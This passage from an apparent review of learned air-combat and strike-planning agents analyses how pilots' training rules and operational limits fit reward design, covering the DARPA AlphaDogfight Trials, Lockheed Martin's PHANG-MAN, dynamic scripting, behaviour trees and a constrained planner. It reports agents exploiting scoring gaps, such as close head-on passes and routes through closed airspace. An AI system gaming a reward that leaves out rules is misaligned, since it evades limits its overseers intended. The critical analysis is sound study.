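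According to the Center for Public Integrity, the 500-foot rule prevents collisions and keeps pilots out of debris. A pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage, and metal sucked into the engine can bring down the aircraft. The scoring covered neither danger. Pope and colleagues, who built Lockheed Martin's agent, list only two ways for an aircraft to lose health in the simulator: the opponent's gun and the altitude floor. After a head-on kill at 500 feet, Heron's agent won, even though a real aircraft would have had almost no time to avoid the wreckage.

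Collisions are mainly a concern in practice fights, where there are people in the other aircraft and nobody means to destroy it. Debris is a danger in war too. An air force might accept that danger for a cheap uncrewed aircraft, but it would be accepting aircraft losses in exchange for kills. The contest did not show this trade-off, because an aircraft that flew through its victim's wreckage survived.

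Another reason human pilots avoid head-on gun attacks is that they would usually miss. A Navy F/A-18 squadron commander, writing in The War Zone after the contest, estimated that a pilot in a normal head-on pass has about three seconds to track the target, judge its range, aim ahead of it and fire, while also avoiding a collision. Training rules ban such shots, so most pilots have no habit of trying them in combat either. Heron's agent managed them repeatedly. The ban therefore puts human pilots at little disadvantage, but it would have removed this agent's main way of winning.

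The scoring formula gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose that two aircraft close head-on at a constant speed and the attacker keeps its nose on the target. Damage builds up faster as the distance shrinks, and an attacker that breaks off at a distance of $b$ feet has scored this share of the damage available in the pass:

$$\left(\frac{3000-b}{2500}\right)^2 \qquad \text{for } 500 \le b \le 3000$$

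An attacker that breaks off at 1,500 feet does 36% of the total damage, and one that breaks off at 1,000 feet does 64%, so the last 500 feet of the cone account for more than a third. An attacker that followed the U.S. Air Force rule on front-quarter gun attacks would score nothing.

After the knockout, Heron's agent fought a pilot with the call sign "Banger". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* identifies him as a member of the District of Columbia Air National Guard who had recently graduated from the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course. DeMay and colleagues describe the agent making quick kills as the two aircraft first met. Banger survived the early passes only in the fifth fight, by manoeuvring hard out of the agent's plane of turn, but he still lost. The Navy commander counted 15 valid gun attacks by the agent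 and none by the pilot.

Some conditions favoured Banger. His virtual-reality headset pointed to the opponent when it was out of view and flashed red when he was taking damage. He also felt no acceleration. In the last fight both aircraft turned for a long time at nine times the force of gravity, which a pilot in a real jet can bear only briefly and with great effort. But DeMay and colleagues note that he used tactics like those F-16 pilots normally use, so he fought with habits formed under training rules against an agent that had never had to follow those rules. Five fights against one pilot are also a small sample. If the fights were independent, an agent with a true win rate of 55% would win all five about one time in twenty.

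### How Lockheed Martin turned pilots' advice into numbers

The runner-up was PHANG-MAN ("Policy Hierarchy for Adaptive Novel Generation of MANeuvers"), a hierarchical agent that Pope and colleagues built at Lockheed Martin. Its top-level policy, the selector, switches between three specialised policies called control zone, aggressive shooter and conservative shooter.

Fighter pilots' knowledge went mainly into the control-zone policy. Pope and colleagues took their definition of this zone from a naval flight training manual. The zone is roughly a cone behind the opponent's tail, 20 degrees wide at 2,000 feet and 40 degrees wide at 4,000. They then wrote a reward with six terms, covering position, closing speed, shots by the agent, shots by the opponent, altitude and distance.

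The position term expresses a tactical principle as a numerical reward. While the agent is behind its opponent, it gains up to one point per step, with the full point when its nose is on the target. While it is in front, it loses about one point per step wherever it is pointing. A head-on attack is therefore penalised, but it can still be worthwhile because holding the nose on the target at a good range earns three points per step. If the opponent is aiming back, the agent also loses about three points, and the attack is no longer worthwhile. The policy favours attacks from behind, as pilots do, but will attack from in front if the shot is good enough.

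The altitude rule became the following penalty at each step, where $h$ is the height above the ground in feet:

$$r_{\text{altitude}} = -4\left[1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-(h-1300)/20}}\right]$$

The penalty is almost zero at 1,400 feet, two points at 1,300 and nearly the full four at 1,200. The agent therefore begins to lose reward well above the 1,000-foot floor, while it may still have room to pull out of a dive. Replacing 1,300 with 5,300 would adapt the penalty to the Air Force's 5,000-foot training floor with the same margin. As written, the term barely reduced the agent's reward at 1,500 feet, which is 3,500 feet too low for unrestricted practice combat.

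Whether a penalty works also depends on the reward for ignoring it. The conservative shooter received three points per step for a steady shot and lost four for flying low, so taking the shot from 1,100 feet left it one point worse off. The final version of the selector lost the same four points for flying low but received up to five per step for a shot, so it could still gain a point.

The control-zone policy also had a penalty for coming too close, centred on a distance of 800 feet. (The published formula penalises distances above 800 feet, which must be a misprint.) The penalty resembled the pilots' separation rule, but the designers added it to stop the agent from overshooting an opponent it was chasing. It applied only behind the opponent and faded away in front, so a head-on pass at 100 feet would have incurred no penalty under this term.

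The two shooter policies had no position term in their rewards, so they learned to attack from any direction. The aggressive shooter received more reward for close shots and gave less weight to an opponent aiming at it from far away. The conservative shooter was rewarded about equally for shots at all ranges, and it also tried to evade at all ranges.

The two experts who watched playbacks also influenced these rewards, but Pope and colleagues do not report what the experts objected to or what changed as a result. Readers therefore cannot tell which numbers in the published final formulas came from a pilot's judgement and which from an engineer's tuning.

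### Doctrine as an option

The selector determined how much the pilots' principle counted in a fight. In its final version, its reward depended on pointing at the opponent, scoring, avoiding the opponent's gun and staying above the floor, but not on being behind the opponent. It could use the control-zone policy when that led to good shots and switch to a shooter when a head-on attack was more promising, so the agent was free to depart from doctrine.

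Up to the sixth version, the selector had more reason to fly as pilots do, because it lost reward whenever it was not directly behind its opponent. In the seventh, the designers replaced that penalty with the one for pointing away. After that, only one of the three policies still favoured attacking from behind, and the selector did not have to use it.

The selector did use all three specialised policies. When Pope and colleagues tested the policies separately, the aggressive shooter did best in fights that began head-on, and the control-zone policy did best from neutral positions, where manoeuvring mattered more. The selector also used the policies in quite different proportions against an aircraft that moved at random than against a copy of itself.

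PHANG-MAN also fought a graduate of the F-16 weapons instructor course and won 5–0. It took aggressive shots from head-on and from the side, and took advantage whenever the pilot mistakenly gave up the control zone. It combined pilots' own idea of a good position with attacks that their training rules forbid.

### Thirteen versions compared

Lockheed Martin tested each version of the agent in 300 fights, 100 against each of three opponents. One opponent was the first version of the agent, and the other two were the conservative and aggressive shooters flying alone. The fights came from 50 starting positions, which the agent flew from both sides. Adding up the results over all three opponents gives these totals for five of the versions:

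| Agent | Selector's reward, apart from shots by either side | Wins | Losses | Draws | Wins minus losses | Losses through the altitude floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Being behind the opponent, altitude | 157 | 105 | 38 | 52 | 5 |
| 7 | Pointing at the opponent, altitude | 181 | 70 | 49 | 111 | 1 |
| 9b | Pointing at the opponent, altitude | 191 | 57 | 52 | 134 | 0 |
| 10 | Nothing further | 150 | 59 | 91 | 91 | 3 |
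| 11b | Pointing at the opponent, altitude | 184 | 58 | 58 | 126 | 3 |

The improvement from 52 for Agent 1 to 134 for Agent 9b, which Lockheed Martin entered in the final, is too large to be chance, at about four standard errors if the fights were independent. The designers chose 9b because it had the best total, and this selection probably inflates its figure a little. All three opponents also came from Lockheed Martin's own work, although the team picked them because they resembled earlier versions of competitors' agents.

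Agent 9b lost none of its 300 fights by breaching the altitude floor. That is just enough to show with 95% confidence that its breach rate against these opponents is below 1%, again assuming that fights are independent. The selector's altitude penalty worked in practice, although the reward for a good shot could in principle have outweighed it. Each of the three policies also had its own altitude penalty, which may explain this result.

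Comparing Agents 7 and 10 comes closest to testing how much the extra reward terms helped. Agent 7's selector learned with the pointing and altitude terms and scored 111, while Agent 10's learned only from shots given and taken and scored 91. Agent 10 lost fewer fights than Agent 7, but it also won many fewer and drew nearly twice as many. This fits the idea that a selector without guidance between shots learns less about how to get into position to shoot.

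The comparison between Agent 7 and Agent 10 is not a clean ablation, a test that removes one component and keeps everything else the same. Agent 10's control-zone policy trained for four weeks and Agent 7's for three. The designers also removed two terms at once, so the result cannot separate the effect of the altitude rule from that of the pointing advice. The three specialised policies kept their own altitude penalties, so Agent 10 still had altitude rules.

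Chance could also account for the gap, since a difference of 20 is about one standard error. Other small changes moved the total by similar amounts. It fell from 111 to 98 between Agents 7 and 8, when the designers cut the number of decimals the selector used, and rose by 18 between Agents 9a and 9b after one more day of training. Agent 11b used the same three policies as Agent 10 with the two terms restored, and scored 126. That comparison shows a difference in the same direction with the control-zone policy held constant, but Agent 11b's selector had trained from a different mix of starting positions.

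The larger gap for judging pilots' rules is that Lockheed Martin's tables, which separate wins by gun from wins by altitude, do not record how often an agent came within 500 feet of its opponent or fired from in front.

### Why PHANG-MAN lost the final

In most fights of the final against Heron, PHANG-MAN did not survive the first head-on exchange, and the winner often had little health left. Pope and colleagues found that their agent scored 7% more shots than Heron's, but from further away, so each did less damage on average. Within 800 feet, PHANG-MAN seemed to stop attacking and position itself for the next pass, while Heron's agent kept attacking. When PHANG-MAN survived the first exchange, it generally gained the better position and kept it.

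The team suspected its decision to multiply the health of both aircraft by ten during training. The change was meant to give the agent more practice with shots, and it made a single pass less likely to decide the fight. The agent's inputs also left out its opponent's remaining health, so it could not detect when one more second of firing would win.

The published reward formulas suggest another cause. They reduce the reward for a shot at close range, to only about 2% of its full value at 800 feet, although the contest's damage rate at that distance was 88% of the maximum. The penalty for being in the opponent's sights remained nearly at full strength down to 500 feet. An agent trained on them therefore had a good reason to break off at about 800 feet in a head-on pass. By the scoring formula, breaking off there gives up 23% of the damage available in the pass, which could easily change the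 result of a fight that the opponent survives with little health.

The 16–4 result does not show that Lockheed's agent lost because its designers listened to pilots. Pope and colleagues do not say that the close-range reduction came from pilots, and the two companies' agents differed in far more than how they handled head-on attacks. The Lockheed team argues that its agent could make a trustworthy wingman where self-preservation matters most and nose-to-nose attacks are not feasible. The agent's strong record after surviving the first exchange gives this some support, but no round of the trials penalised nose-to-nose attacks, so the claim went untested.

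### The organisers' two warnings

APL's engineers trained their own agents for the contest. Drawing on that work, DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping often encourages behaviour that the designers did not intend or that goes against the spirit of the game. They add that it can also keep the agent from finding the best policies, because the developer has already specified part of the solution.

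PHANG-MAN's retreat at 800 feet illustrates both problems. Nobody wanted the agent to let a nearly beaten opponent go, and a reward that followed the contest's damage formula at close range would have given it more reason to keep attacking. Potential-based shaping would have avoided the second problem because it leaves the best policy unchanged, but most of Lockheed Martin's reward terms rewarded or penalised the agent at every step for its current situation.

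DeMay and colleagues prefer a curriculum, in which the agent starts with an easier task and moves towards the real one as it improves. They combined this with self-play against a growing library of earlier agents, and they say a well-designed curriculum can make reward shaping unnecessary. This works well for a team that wants to win the game as it stands, but it does not help with a rule that the game leaves out, because an agent that has finished the curriculum still learns from a score that does not penalise close passes.

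The second warning applies to restrictions that nobody meant to add, such as the fading reward at close range, and not to rules that pilots impose on purpose, such as 500 feet of separation.

The first warning applies to the contest itself as much as to reward shaping. The contest gave the most points for damage at 500 feet and no penalty for going closer, so even an agent trained on the unshaped score had reason to attack as Heron's did. Close head-on passes were a good tactic in the simple game the organisers had written to find out whether AI could dogfight.

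### What a contest with artificial rules can show

The contest showed that, under its rules, learned agents could out-fly and out-aim an expert pilot in a simulator that gave them complete information. Two agents from different companies did so without losing a fight. DARPA's programme manager, Daniel Javorsek, who co-wrote the Lockheed Martin paper, said at the time that the agent had beaten the pilot "in this limited environment", according to DARPA. He told Fortune (2020) that pilots never trust results from simulation alone.

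Javorsek also said that the winning AI might have exploited a flaw in the simulator by "latching onto some weird digital artefact", as Verdict reported. Lockheed Martin's engineers found that even tiny numerical differences could change the result of a fight. When they ran identical networks with identical inputs on two types of graphics processor, the outputs differed by about one part in a million. At 50 actions per second, these differences added up and turned some of the agent's would-be wins into losses. The team solved this by rounding the numbers. A real F-16 differs from its computer model by much more than one part in a million, so wins in the simulator were weak evidence about wins in the air. The X-62A test aircraft later flew its first AI-controlled dogfight, which Fortune (2024) dates to September 2023.

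The contest could not test whether agents would obey rules of engagement, because each agent faced only one other aircraft and could treat it as an enemy from the start. The Navy commander in The War Zone considered this and the agents' perfect information significant limitations, but he was impressed enough to want AI to help with the weapons in his own cockpit.

The trials showed that at least one tactic forbidden by the training rules was extremely effective under this scoring. They did not measure how much following those rules would reduce an agent's performance. That would require comparing the same agent trained with and without the 500-foot rule, and the published accounts of the trials include no such comparison. If Heron's agent had lost points for close passes, it might have found another way to win nearly as often, or it might have lost most of its advantage.

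## Simulation studies: learned policies inside hand-written rules

In PHANG-MAN, a learned selector decided when to fly as pilots' doctrine recommends. Three other research groups, working in simulation, write a structure that people can read and leave different parts of it to learning. In a Dutch project, people write every behaviour, and the choice among them is learned. In a Brazilian project, people write everything except how the aircraft manoeuvres in an engagement. A Swiss group defines only a few roles, and both the flying and the choice of role are learned.

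### Dynamic scripting: choosing among written behaviours

Many simulator opponents run on finite-state machines. These consist of states, such as "patrol" or "approach", each with its own behaviour, and of transitions that determine when the aircraft moves from one state to another. The Royal Netherlands Air Force builds its opponents this way, in a program that lets users drag and drop the states on screen, but these opponents do not adapt to the pilots they fight. Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues (2016), in *Rapid Adaptation of Air Combat Behaviour*, made them adapt with dynamic scripting, a form of reinforcement learning that Spronck, Ponsen and colleagues (2006), in *Adaptive game AI with dynamic scripting*, had proposed for commercial computer games. It works as follows:

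1. Experts write one or more versions of each state. One version of "patrol" might fly back and forth between two points, and another might fly a triangle.
2. Each version has a weight. Before a fight, the algorithm draws one version of every state at random, and versions with more weight are more likely to come up.
3. The drawn versions form a complete state machine, which flies the aircraft for the whole fight.
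4. After a win, the algorithm adds 50 to the weight of each version it used. After any other result, it subtracts 25.

Suppose a state has two versions, each with a weight of 100. If the algorithm draws one and wins, that version has a 60% chance of selection in the next fight. If it loses, the chance falls to 43%. Because a win adds twice as much weight as a loss removes, a version gains weight on average if it wins more than a third of its fights. Toubman and colleagues note that the algorithm therefore adopts a solution faster than it abandons one.

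The algorithm never changes a version or adds new ones, so an expert who has approved all the versions has approved everything the agent can do within a single state. Toubman and colleagues consider this essential, because users must be able to verify that generated behaviour complies with doctrine "and by extension, ethics". Their method can include rules about ethical decisions, but they did not write any.

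Even if people approve each part of a policy, the parts may not work well together. Toubman's thesis describes pretests in which the algorithm recombined loose if-then rules without a state machine. People could read every rule, yet the aircraft looked erratic and indecisive. For example, an aircraft attacking one opponent while under attack from another would waver between attacking and defending itself, because small movements by the opponents triggered different rules. Toubman thought this behaviour might work well in automated simulations but considered it unacceptable in training with human pilots. The switch to state machines was meant to prevent it, since only one state can be active at a time.

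### Eighteen rules against two tactics

Toubman and colleagues divided an operational beyond-visual-range tactic for two fighters into ten states and wrote alternative versions of states, eight in total, which made 18 rules. These rules allow at most 256 state machines per aircraft and, because the leader and the wingman learned separately, 65,536 combinations for the pair. An expert cannot watch every combination, although reading the 18 rules is easy.

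The adaptive pair fought two opponents that did not learn and used either the same original tactic or one that the researchers had designed to defeat it. The researchers ran each series of 50 fights ten times. The adaptive pair won only if it hit an opponent, so a fight without hits counted as a loss.

| Opponents' tactic | Wins with the original tactic, no learning | Typical wins with dynamic scripting | Best result |
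|---|---|---|---|
| The same tactic | 46% | 55% | 80% |
| The counter-tactic | 13% | About 50% | 80% |

The 80% win rate against the same tactic could be due to luck. Each point averages ten runs, so 80% means eight wins. A pair with a steady win rate of 55% would do at least that well at about five of the 50 points by chance, and the adaptive pair did so at three. Against the counter-tactic, the peak lasted for about 15 fights, which is harder to explain by luck. Performance then fell back to about 50%. Toubman and colleagues attribute the drop to random factors in the simulation, such as whether missiles hit, and suggest giving the algorithm a memory of tactics that worked before.

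Learning may have had little to do with the rise from 13% to about 50%, the largest gain in the experiment. The pair was already winning about half its fights early in the series, when the weights had had little time to change. The eight new versions that people had written probably explain much of the improvement. Toubman and colleagues acknowledge that the adaptive pair had more options than the original tactic. The experiment did not include a pair that drew from the same 18 rules at random, without updating the weights, to show how much the learning added.

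Toubman later tested the method with sixteen serving Dutch F-16 pilots and one former pilot. They flew in a simulator against groups of four opponents, without knowing whether professionals or dynamic scripting had produced the opponents' behaviour. Five weapons instructors then rated recordings of the fights on nine items. Their ratings of the two kinds of opponent were statistically equivalent on six items and inconclusive on one. The generated opponents scored higher on the other two, which were how often they came within threatening range and how often they responded to the reach of the pilots' weapons. Ratings counted as equivalent if their averages differed by less than a set margin. For the six equivalent items, this margin was between 0.6 and 0.9 points on a five-point scale, so noticeable differences could have gone undetected. One instructor found some of the generated manoeuvres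 interesting for training but unrealistic, because they brought no direct tactical advantage.

The instructors judged recordings and did not inspect the state machines. Toubman considers the models readable because they consist of readable rules, but leaves the question of how accessible experts find them to future work. Users could plausibly check these agents against doctrine, but neither study tested this.

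### One learned node in a behaviour tree

A behaviour tree lets written rules override learned behaviour. Each node returns a status of running, success or failure. A "sequence" node succeeds if all the nodes below it succeed, and a "fallback" node succeeds if any of them does. *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (2026) gives the example of a tree that checks whether the machine is safe from a forklift. If the check fails, the whole tree fails and an emergency stop follows, whatever the learned part was doing.

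João Dantas, Marcos Maximo and Takashi Yoneyama of Brazil's Aeronautics Institute of Technology applied this design to combat beyond visual range in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*. The learned policy in their fighter's engagement node sets a heading and an airspeed and holds them for about five seconds, but it does not choose when to fire. The other branches, such as collision avoidance, keep their hand-written rules.

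Two simulated blue F-16s faced two opposing F-16s head-on at 25,000 feet, 20 to 60 nautical miles apart. In one version, only the blue leader learned, while its wingman and both opponents followed rules written by experts. In the other, both blue aircraft used the same learned policy and shared their view of the fight. The fight ended when any aircraft was eliminated or a higher-priority branch of the tree took over.

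That last condition limits what the policy can learn about the written rules, because in training it never experiences what happens after a handover. The reward also does not penalise the policy for causing one. An agent in a poor position loses reward at every step, so it could benefit from triggering a written branch, which ends the fight and stops the losses. Dantas and colleagues do not report how often the written branches took over, so it is unclear whether the policy learned to avoid them, learned to trigger them or rarely met them.

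### Rewarding the team

The main term in the reward concerns where the aircraft are pointing. For blue aircraft $i$ and red aircraft $j$, let $\alpha_{ij}$ be the angle between the blue aircraft's nose and the direction of the red one, and let $\beta_{ij}$ be the same angle measured from the red aircraft's nose. The team's reward is the average over all pairs:

$$r = \frac{1}{n_B\,n_R}\sum_{i=1}^{n_B}\sum_{j=1}^{n_R}\frac{\beta_{ij}-\alpha_{ij}}{180^\circ}$$

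A pair contributes +1 if blue points straight at red while red points directly away, and −1 if the positions are reversed. If all four aircraft fly east in a line, with one blue aircraft at the back, the two red ones in the middle and the other blue aircraft in front, the rear blue aircraft has a perfect position on both opponents, but its partner has both of them directly behind it. The contributions cancel out, so the team earns nothing. If each aircraft had its own reward, the one at the back would earn the maximum while its partner was in danger. A smaller term gives extra credit for a speed advantage combined with a good angle on the nearest opponent.

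In early trials with individual rewards, Dantas and colleagues saw aircraft pursue conflicting goals and leave the formation uncovered. They describe these trials as qualitative, not as a controlled comparison. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled comparison in another simulator that found the opposite. Agents that received half of their teammates' points on top of their own performed worse than agents with individual rewards. One type of aircraft did better under sharing and the other did worse, which suggests that the weaker type was collecting points for its partners' work. These agents shared rewards for kills and losses, whereas the reward used by Dantas and colleagues measures position, so both results can be right, but a team reward does not reliably produce teamwork.

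Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots reviewed recorded fights from the best-performing of four learning algorithms. They recognised mutual support, coordinated manoeuvres and adaptive targeting from their own training, although the designers had not scripted any of these. This is encouraging but informal evidence that a simple reward can lead to behaviour that pilots consider sound. Dantas and colleagues do not say how many pilots took part, and they report no ratings and no comparison with recordings of scripted aircraft. They report reward and fight length but no win rate, and a short fight can end in a win or a loss.

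The aircraft also flew at a constant altitude, so the agent never had to manage a dive or stay above a minimum altitude. Its opponents did not adapt, and Dantas and colleagues warn that the policy may have learned to beat one predictable enemy. They plan to add a third dimension and opponents that learn through self-play. The same project also trained models to imitate a pilot's recorded flights.

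### A learned commander

In the Swiss design, a learned commander policy assigns each dogfighting aircraft one of three roles: attack, engage (get into position behind an enemy) or defend (get away). Selmonaj and colleagues defined the roles, trained a policy for each, froze all three policies and then trained the commander.

Selmonaj and colleagues reported in their paper on human engagement that agents with this commander won 80% of simulated fights between teams of ten. Their more detailed study found win rates of 80% with one training algorithm and 83% with another, over 1,000 fights each. The opposing aircraft used trained policies for the same three roles but switched between them at random. The win rate therefore shows the value of choosing roles well, but it is weak evidence of how the agents would do against pilots or an enemy that follows a doctrine.

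An agent without the hierarchy won none of its ten-against-ten fights and lost 94%. That agent also lacked the staged training against increasingly capable opponents. The study did not test the hierarchy and the staged training separately, so the hierarchy may explain only part of the difference in results.

Each role is named for what the designers rewarded, but the aircraft may behave differently. All three policies, including "defend", can fire the cannon. An aircraft loses 0.1 points for each shot it fires and 5 for being shot down. Ignoring discounting, a defending aircraft therefore improves its expected score by shooting whenever this reduces its chance of being shot down by more than two percentage points. An opponent inside the simulated cannon's zone has an 80% chance of being destroyed at each step, so a defending aircraft with one in its sights has good reason to fire.

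The opposite also happened in the group's two-dimensional study, where the commander chose between "fight" and "escape". Some aircraft under the "fight" policy fled, for instance when they heavily outnumbered their opponents. Selmonaj and colleagues call this a possible failure, since only the commander should decide when to escape, and suspect that the agents had too little practice in uneven fights.

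Designers could make the role names more reliable with a hard limit that removes the firing command from "defend". An aircraft in that role could then not shoot in self-defence, and it might still fail to keep its distance, because that part of the role would depend on a reward.

The two-dimensional study also shows how a rule can reduce wins. The agents lost two points for shooting down a friendly aircraft. In one variant, the researchers also took two points from the aircraft that was hit, to make both more careful. Friendly kills fell, but more fights ended in a draw. The researchers kept the original penalty and concluded that accepting the risk of friendly fire can improve combat performance. That is a reasonable choice for an experiment on learning, but an air force would not normally let the people who tune the reward decide whether to accept that risk.

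People can join the Swiss simulations from a mock cockpit through VR-Forces, a simulator that defence organisations use. Selmonaj and colleagues say they aim to keep agents "supportive rather than autonomous in life-critical scenarios", but they report no results from human participants, and their system has no step for a person to approve the commander's choices. A person could hardly do so at the current pace, because the commander picks a new role after at most 15 actions by the lower-level policy. If that policy acts at every simulation step, which lasts a hundredth of a second, a person would have to approve a decision for each aircraft about every 0.15 seconds.

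In *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, Black and Darken (2025) also put a learned policy in charge, but scripted the units below it. In their simple ground wargame, a learned manager sends each group of units to an area, and scripts decide how the units move and whom they attack. They report that the combination improved performance. Designers could write a rule about permitted targets into the scripts, and the manager could not override it. The manager would still decide where the units go, and so which enemies they are likely to meet.

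### Novelty and explainability

All these designs reflect an idea that Daniel Javorsek, DARPA's programme manager during the AlphaDogfight Trials, later set out in a briefing. By then he was directing operational testing of the F-35. Javorsek (2022), in *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, describes a tradeoff between novelty, meaning an agent's potential to find new tactics, and explainability, meaning how well people can understand its decisions. He ranks four approaches:

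| Approach | Explainability | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, as in a traditional autopilot | Very high | None |
| Expert system | Good | Limited |
| Hybrid or hierarchical | Some | Some potential |
| Learning from end to end | Very little | High potential |

The briefing presents this ranking as a lesson from the trials and says that hybrids offer the "best of both worlds", although the ranking rates them as moderate on both counts. The briefing gives no data for either claim.

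None of the simulation studies measured both sides of the tradeoff, so they do not test it. Dynamic scripting limits novelty by design because it only recombines what people have written, but nobody measured how well users understood the result. In the pretests with loose rules, people could read every rule, but the aircraft still surprised the researchers. This suggests that behaviour can be hard to predict even when the rules are readable, and a single scale of explainability does not distinguish readability from predictability.

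Dantas and colleagues say that replacing only one node kept their system inspectable. A reader can see from the tree when the learned policy is in control, but the policy itself is a neural network, no easier to inspect than any other. In their review, the pilots recognised familiar behaviour, which is desirable in an agent that should fight as pilots do but is not evidence of novelty. Selmonaj and colleagues report how often their commander chose each role. In the ten-against-ten fights, for example, it chose "attack" 72% of the time with the better algorithm. They leave when and why it made these choices to later work.

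The Swiss hierarchy easily beat the agent without one, in a comparison that should have revealed any loss in performance from adding structure. This fits the theoretical point that restrictions can help when training is limited, but it doesn't show what would happen if both agents had the same staged training and enough of it.

Researchers could test the tradeoff directly by training several agents on the same task with different amounts of hand-written structure. Pilots would study each agent's structure and then predict its next manoeuvre in fights they had not seen. The researchers could compare the accuracy of those predictions with the agents' win rates and with how far their tactics departed from the human-written ones.

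## Simulation studies: operational limits that must not be broken

The most direct measurement so far of how much a limit reduces performance comes from a study of planning air strikes, not controlling a single aircraft. Bagci and colleagues, whose two-situation example showed how many meanings a 5% limit can have, compared those meanings in the wargame simulator Command: Modern Operations. Their planning system is called CONCORD.

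### The CONCORD experiment

The planner makes one decision per mission. It receives a description of the friendly aircraft, the suspected defences, the targets and any closed airspace, and chooses one of 8,640 complete plans. A script then flies the plan in the simulator. More than a quarter of the plans amount to the same choice, to launch nothing.

A mission breaks a limit if fewer than 90% of the crewed aircraft survive, if any survivor returns with less than 15% of its fuel, or if a crewed aircraft enters airspace closed under the rules of engagement. Each mission has four or six crewed aircraft, so losing one breaks the survival limit.

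The reward does not include the limits, such as the fuel minimum and the closed airspace. Destroying all the targets earns 0.40 points and bringing every crewed aircraft home earns 0.35, with smaller terms for factors such as fuel use and time spent within range of the defences. Losing one of four crewed aircraft lowers the reward about as much as leaving 22% of the target value intact. Standing down earns about 0.34, because every aircraft survives.

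The researchers compared seven learning methods. They trained each method three times with different random seeds, and each run used 8,000 missions spread over five scenarios. They then tested each of the 21 trained policies on 200 new variations of every scenario. In one round of tests they flew the policy's most probable plan, which is the one a planning tool would recommend. In another they drew plans at random from the policy, as a tool might do to offer alternatives.

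The accepted violation rate was 5%. In 200 test missions, a policy can have up to 10 violations and still have an estimated rate of 5% or less, but it must have 4 or fewer to show with 95% confidence that its true rate is 5% or less. Failing the stricter test does not prove that a policy breaks limits too often.

### Choosing only from plans that pass a risk check

One of the seven methods had no limits. Four had to keep their average violation rate to 5%, and two of these used the self-adjusting penalty described earlier, the Lagrange multiplier. Another method, designed for tasks with many steps, failed to learn in this one-step task and did not attack in 95% of its tests. The remaining method is the one that Bagci and colleagues propose. It confines the policy to a "certified set" of plans, in four steps:

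1. The planner discards every plan whose strike route crosses closed airspace.
2. Five neural networks, trained on the missions flown so far, predict how likely each remaining plan is to break a limit. A plan enters the set only if even the most pessimistic of the five puts the risk at 5% or less. Standing down is always in the set, so the policy always has an option.
3. For the first three-quarters of training, the learner may also try plans outside the set, but only while violations in that scenario stay below 5% of its missions. One violation uses up the allowance for about 20 missions.
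4. In the last quarter, the learner flies only certified plans, and the networks stop changing. The method then compares the predicted risks with what happened. It sets the accepted risk for each scenario at the highest value for which the missions at or below that risk pass the 95% test.

Calibration, the last step, made a clear difference in one run of one scenario. There, 21 of the 400 calibration missions broke a limit, slightly more than the accepted 5%. The method then cut the accepted risk to 1.3%, and the finished policy's recommended plans broke a limit in 5 of 200 test missions (2.5%).

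### How often the planners broke limits

The table leaves out the method that failed to learn. The bottom two rows are for fixed rules that Bagci and colleagues wrote by hand for comparison.

| Planner | Mean reward | Missions without an attack | Violations, recommended plans | Violations, randomly drawn plans | Highest rate in any scenario and run, recommended plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.686 | 0% | 44.2% | 42.9% | 100% |
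| Average limit, adjustable penalty | 0.581 | 27% | 0.4% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| The same, with closed strike routes removed | 0.570 | 20% | 6.8% | 7.9% | 76.5% |
| Average limit, CPO algorithm | 0.497 | 55% | 1.7% | 5.1% | 17.0% |
| Average limit, FOCOPS algorithm | 0.500 | 47% | 0.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% |
| Certified set | 0.574 | 26% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Always stand down | 0.340 | 100% | 0% | – | 0% |
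| Hand-written "doctrinal" rule | 0.488 | 0.4% | 31.3% | – | 97.0% |

The learner without limits scored highest but broke a limit in 1,325 of 3,000 test missions. In 1,000 of these, crewed aircraft entered closed airspace. In one scenario they did so in every test mission of all three runs, because routes through the closed area scored slightly better. In the other 325 (11% of all missions), crewed aircraft were lost.

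Much of the 44% therefore comes from a rule that was missing from the reward and that a simple route check can enforce. Two methods had that check, and neither entered closed airspace in its 6,000 test missions. The experiment did not include a learner whose only limit was the route check, so it does not show how often such a learner would still lose aircraft. The check did not help keep losses within their limit. The recommended plans of an adjustable-penalty method with the check broke limits in 203 missions, against 12 for the version without it.

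Two policies trained to the average limit repeated the pattern of the two-situation example. They broke limits in 3.4% and 3.9% of their test missions overall, within the 5% budget. But all of each policy's violations occurred in a single scenario, at rates of 17% and 19.5%, the higher almost four times the budget. For each of the two methods, one of the other two training runs stayed within 5% in every scenario, so the outcome depended partly on the random seed.

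The certified-set learner kept its estimated rate within 5% in every run of every scenario, for both recommended and randomly drawn plans. It passed the stricter 95% test in 27 of 30 cases and had five or six violations in each of the other three. For recommended plans, two of the average-limit methods did about as well, with 12 violations each against its 16. For randomly drawn plans, those two methods had 174 and 87 violations, and the certified-set learner had 19. In these tests, the certified set would therefore have greatly helped a planning tool that offers alternatives but done little for one that shows only its best recommendation. Bagci and colleagues attribute part of the gap to unfinished training in the other methods.

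### What the limits cost in reward

The certified-set learner scored 0.112 less than the learner without limits. Any planner scores 0.34 for standing down, and the certified-set learner's gain over that baseline was about two-thirds of the other learner's.

Almost all of that gap comes from missions that the certified-set learner did not carry out effectively. Five scenarios with three runs each give 15 results per learner. In ten of them, the certified-set learner attacked and did real damage to the targets. In those ten, it scored 0.690 and broke a limit in 16 of 2,000 missions, while the learner without limits scored 0.692 and broke a limit in 733. In the other five, the certified-set learner scored about 0.34, against 0.67. It stood down in four of those and chose an attack that destroyed nothing in the fifth.

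All five of these results came from two scenarios, Basin Ridge and Narrow Sea. In each, at least one training run of one of the methods found a plan that destroyed most of the target value and broke no limit in 200 tests. If the certified-set learner had found those plans every time, its average would have been about 0.69, as high as that of the learner without limits. The limits themselves therefore reduced the achievable reward very little in these scenarios, and the reward was lost because training did not reliably find the plans that satisfied them.

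One rule did measurably lower the score. The learner without limits always flew through closed airspace, while the certified-set learner found a legal route and scored about 0.035 less, roughly a tenth of what an attack gained over standing down. The loss would be larger in a scenario where every effective plan is too risky, because the limit would then rule out the attack entirely.

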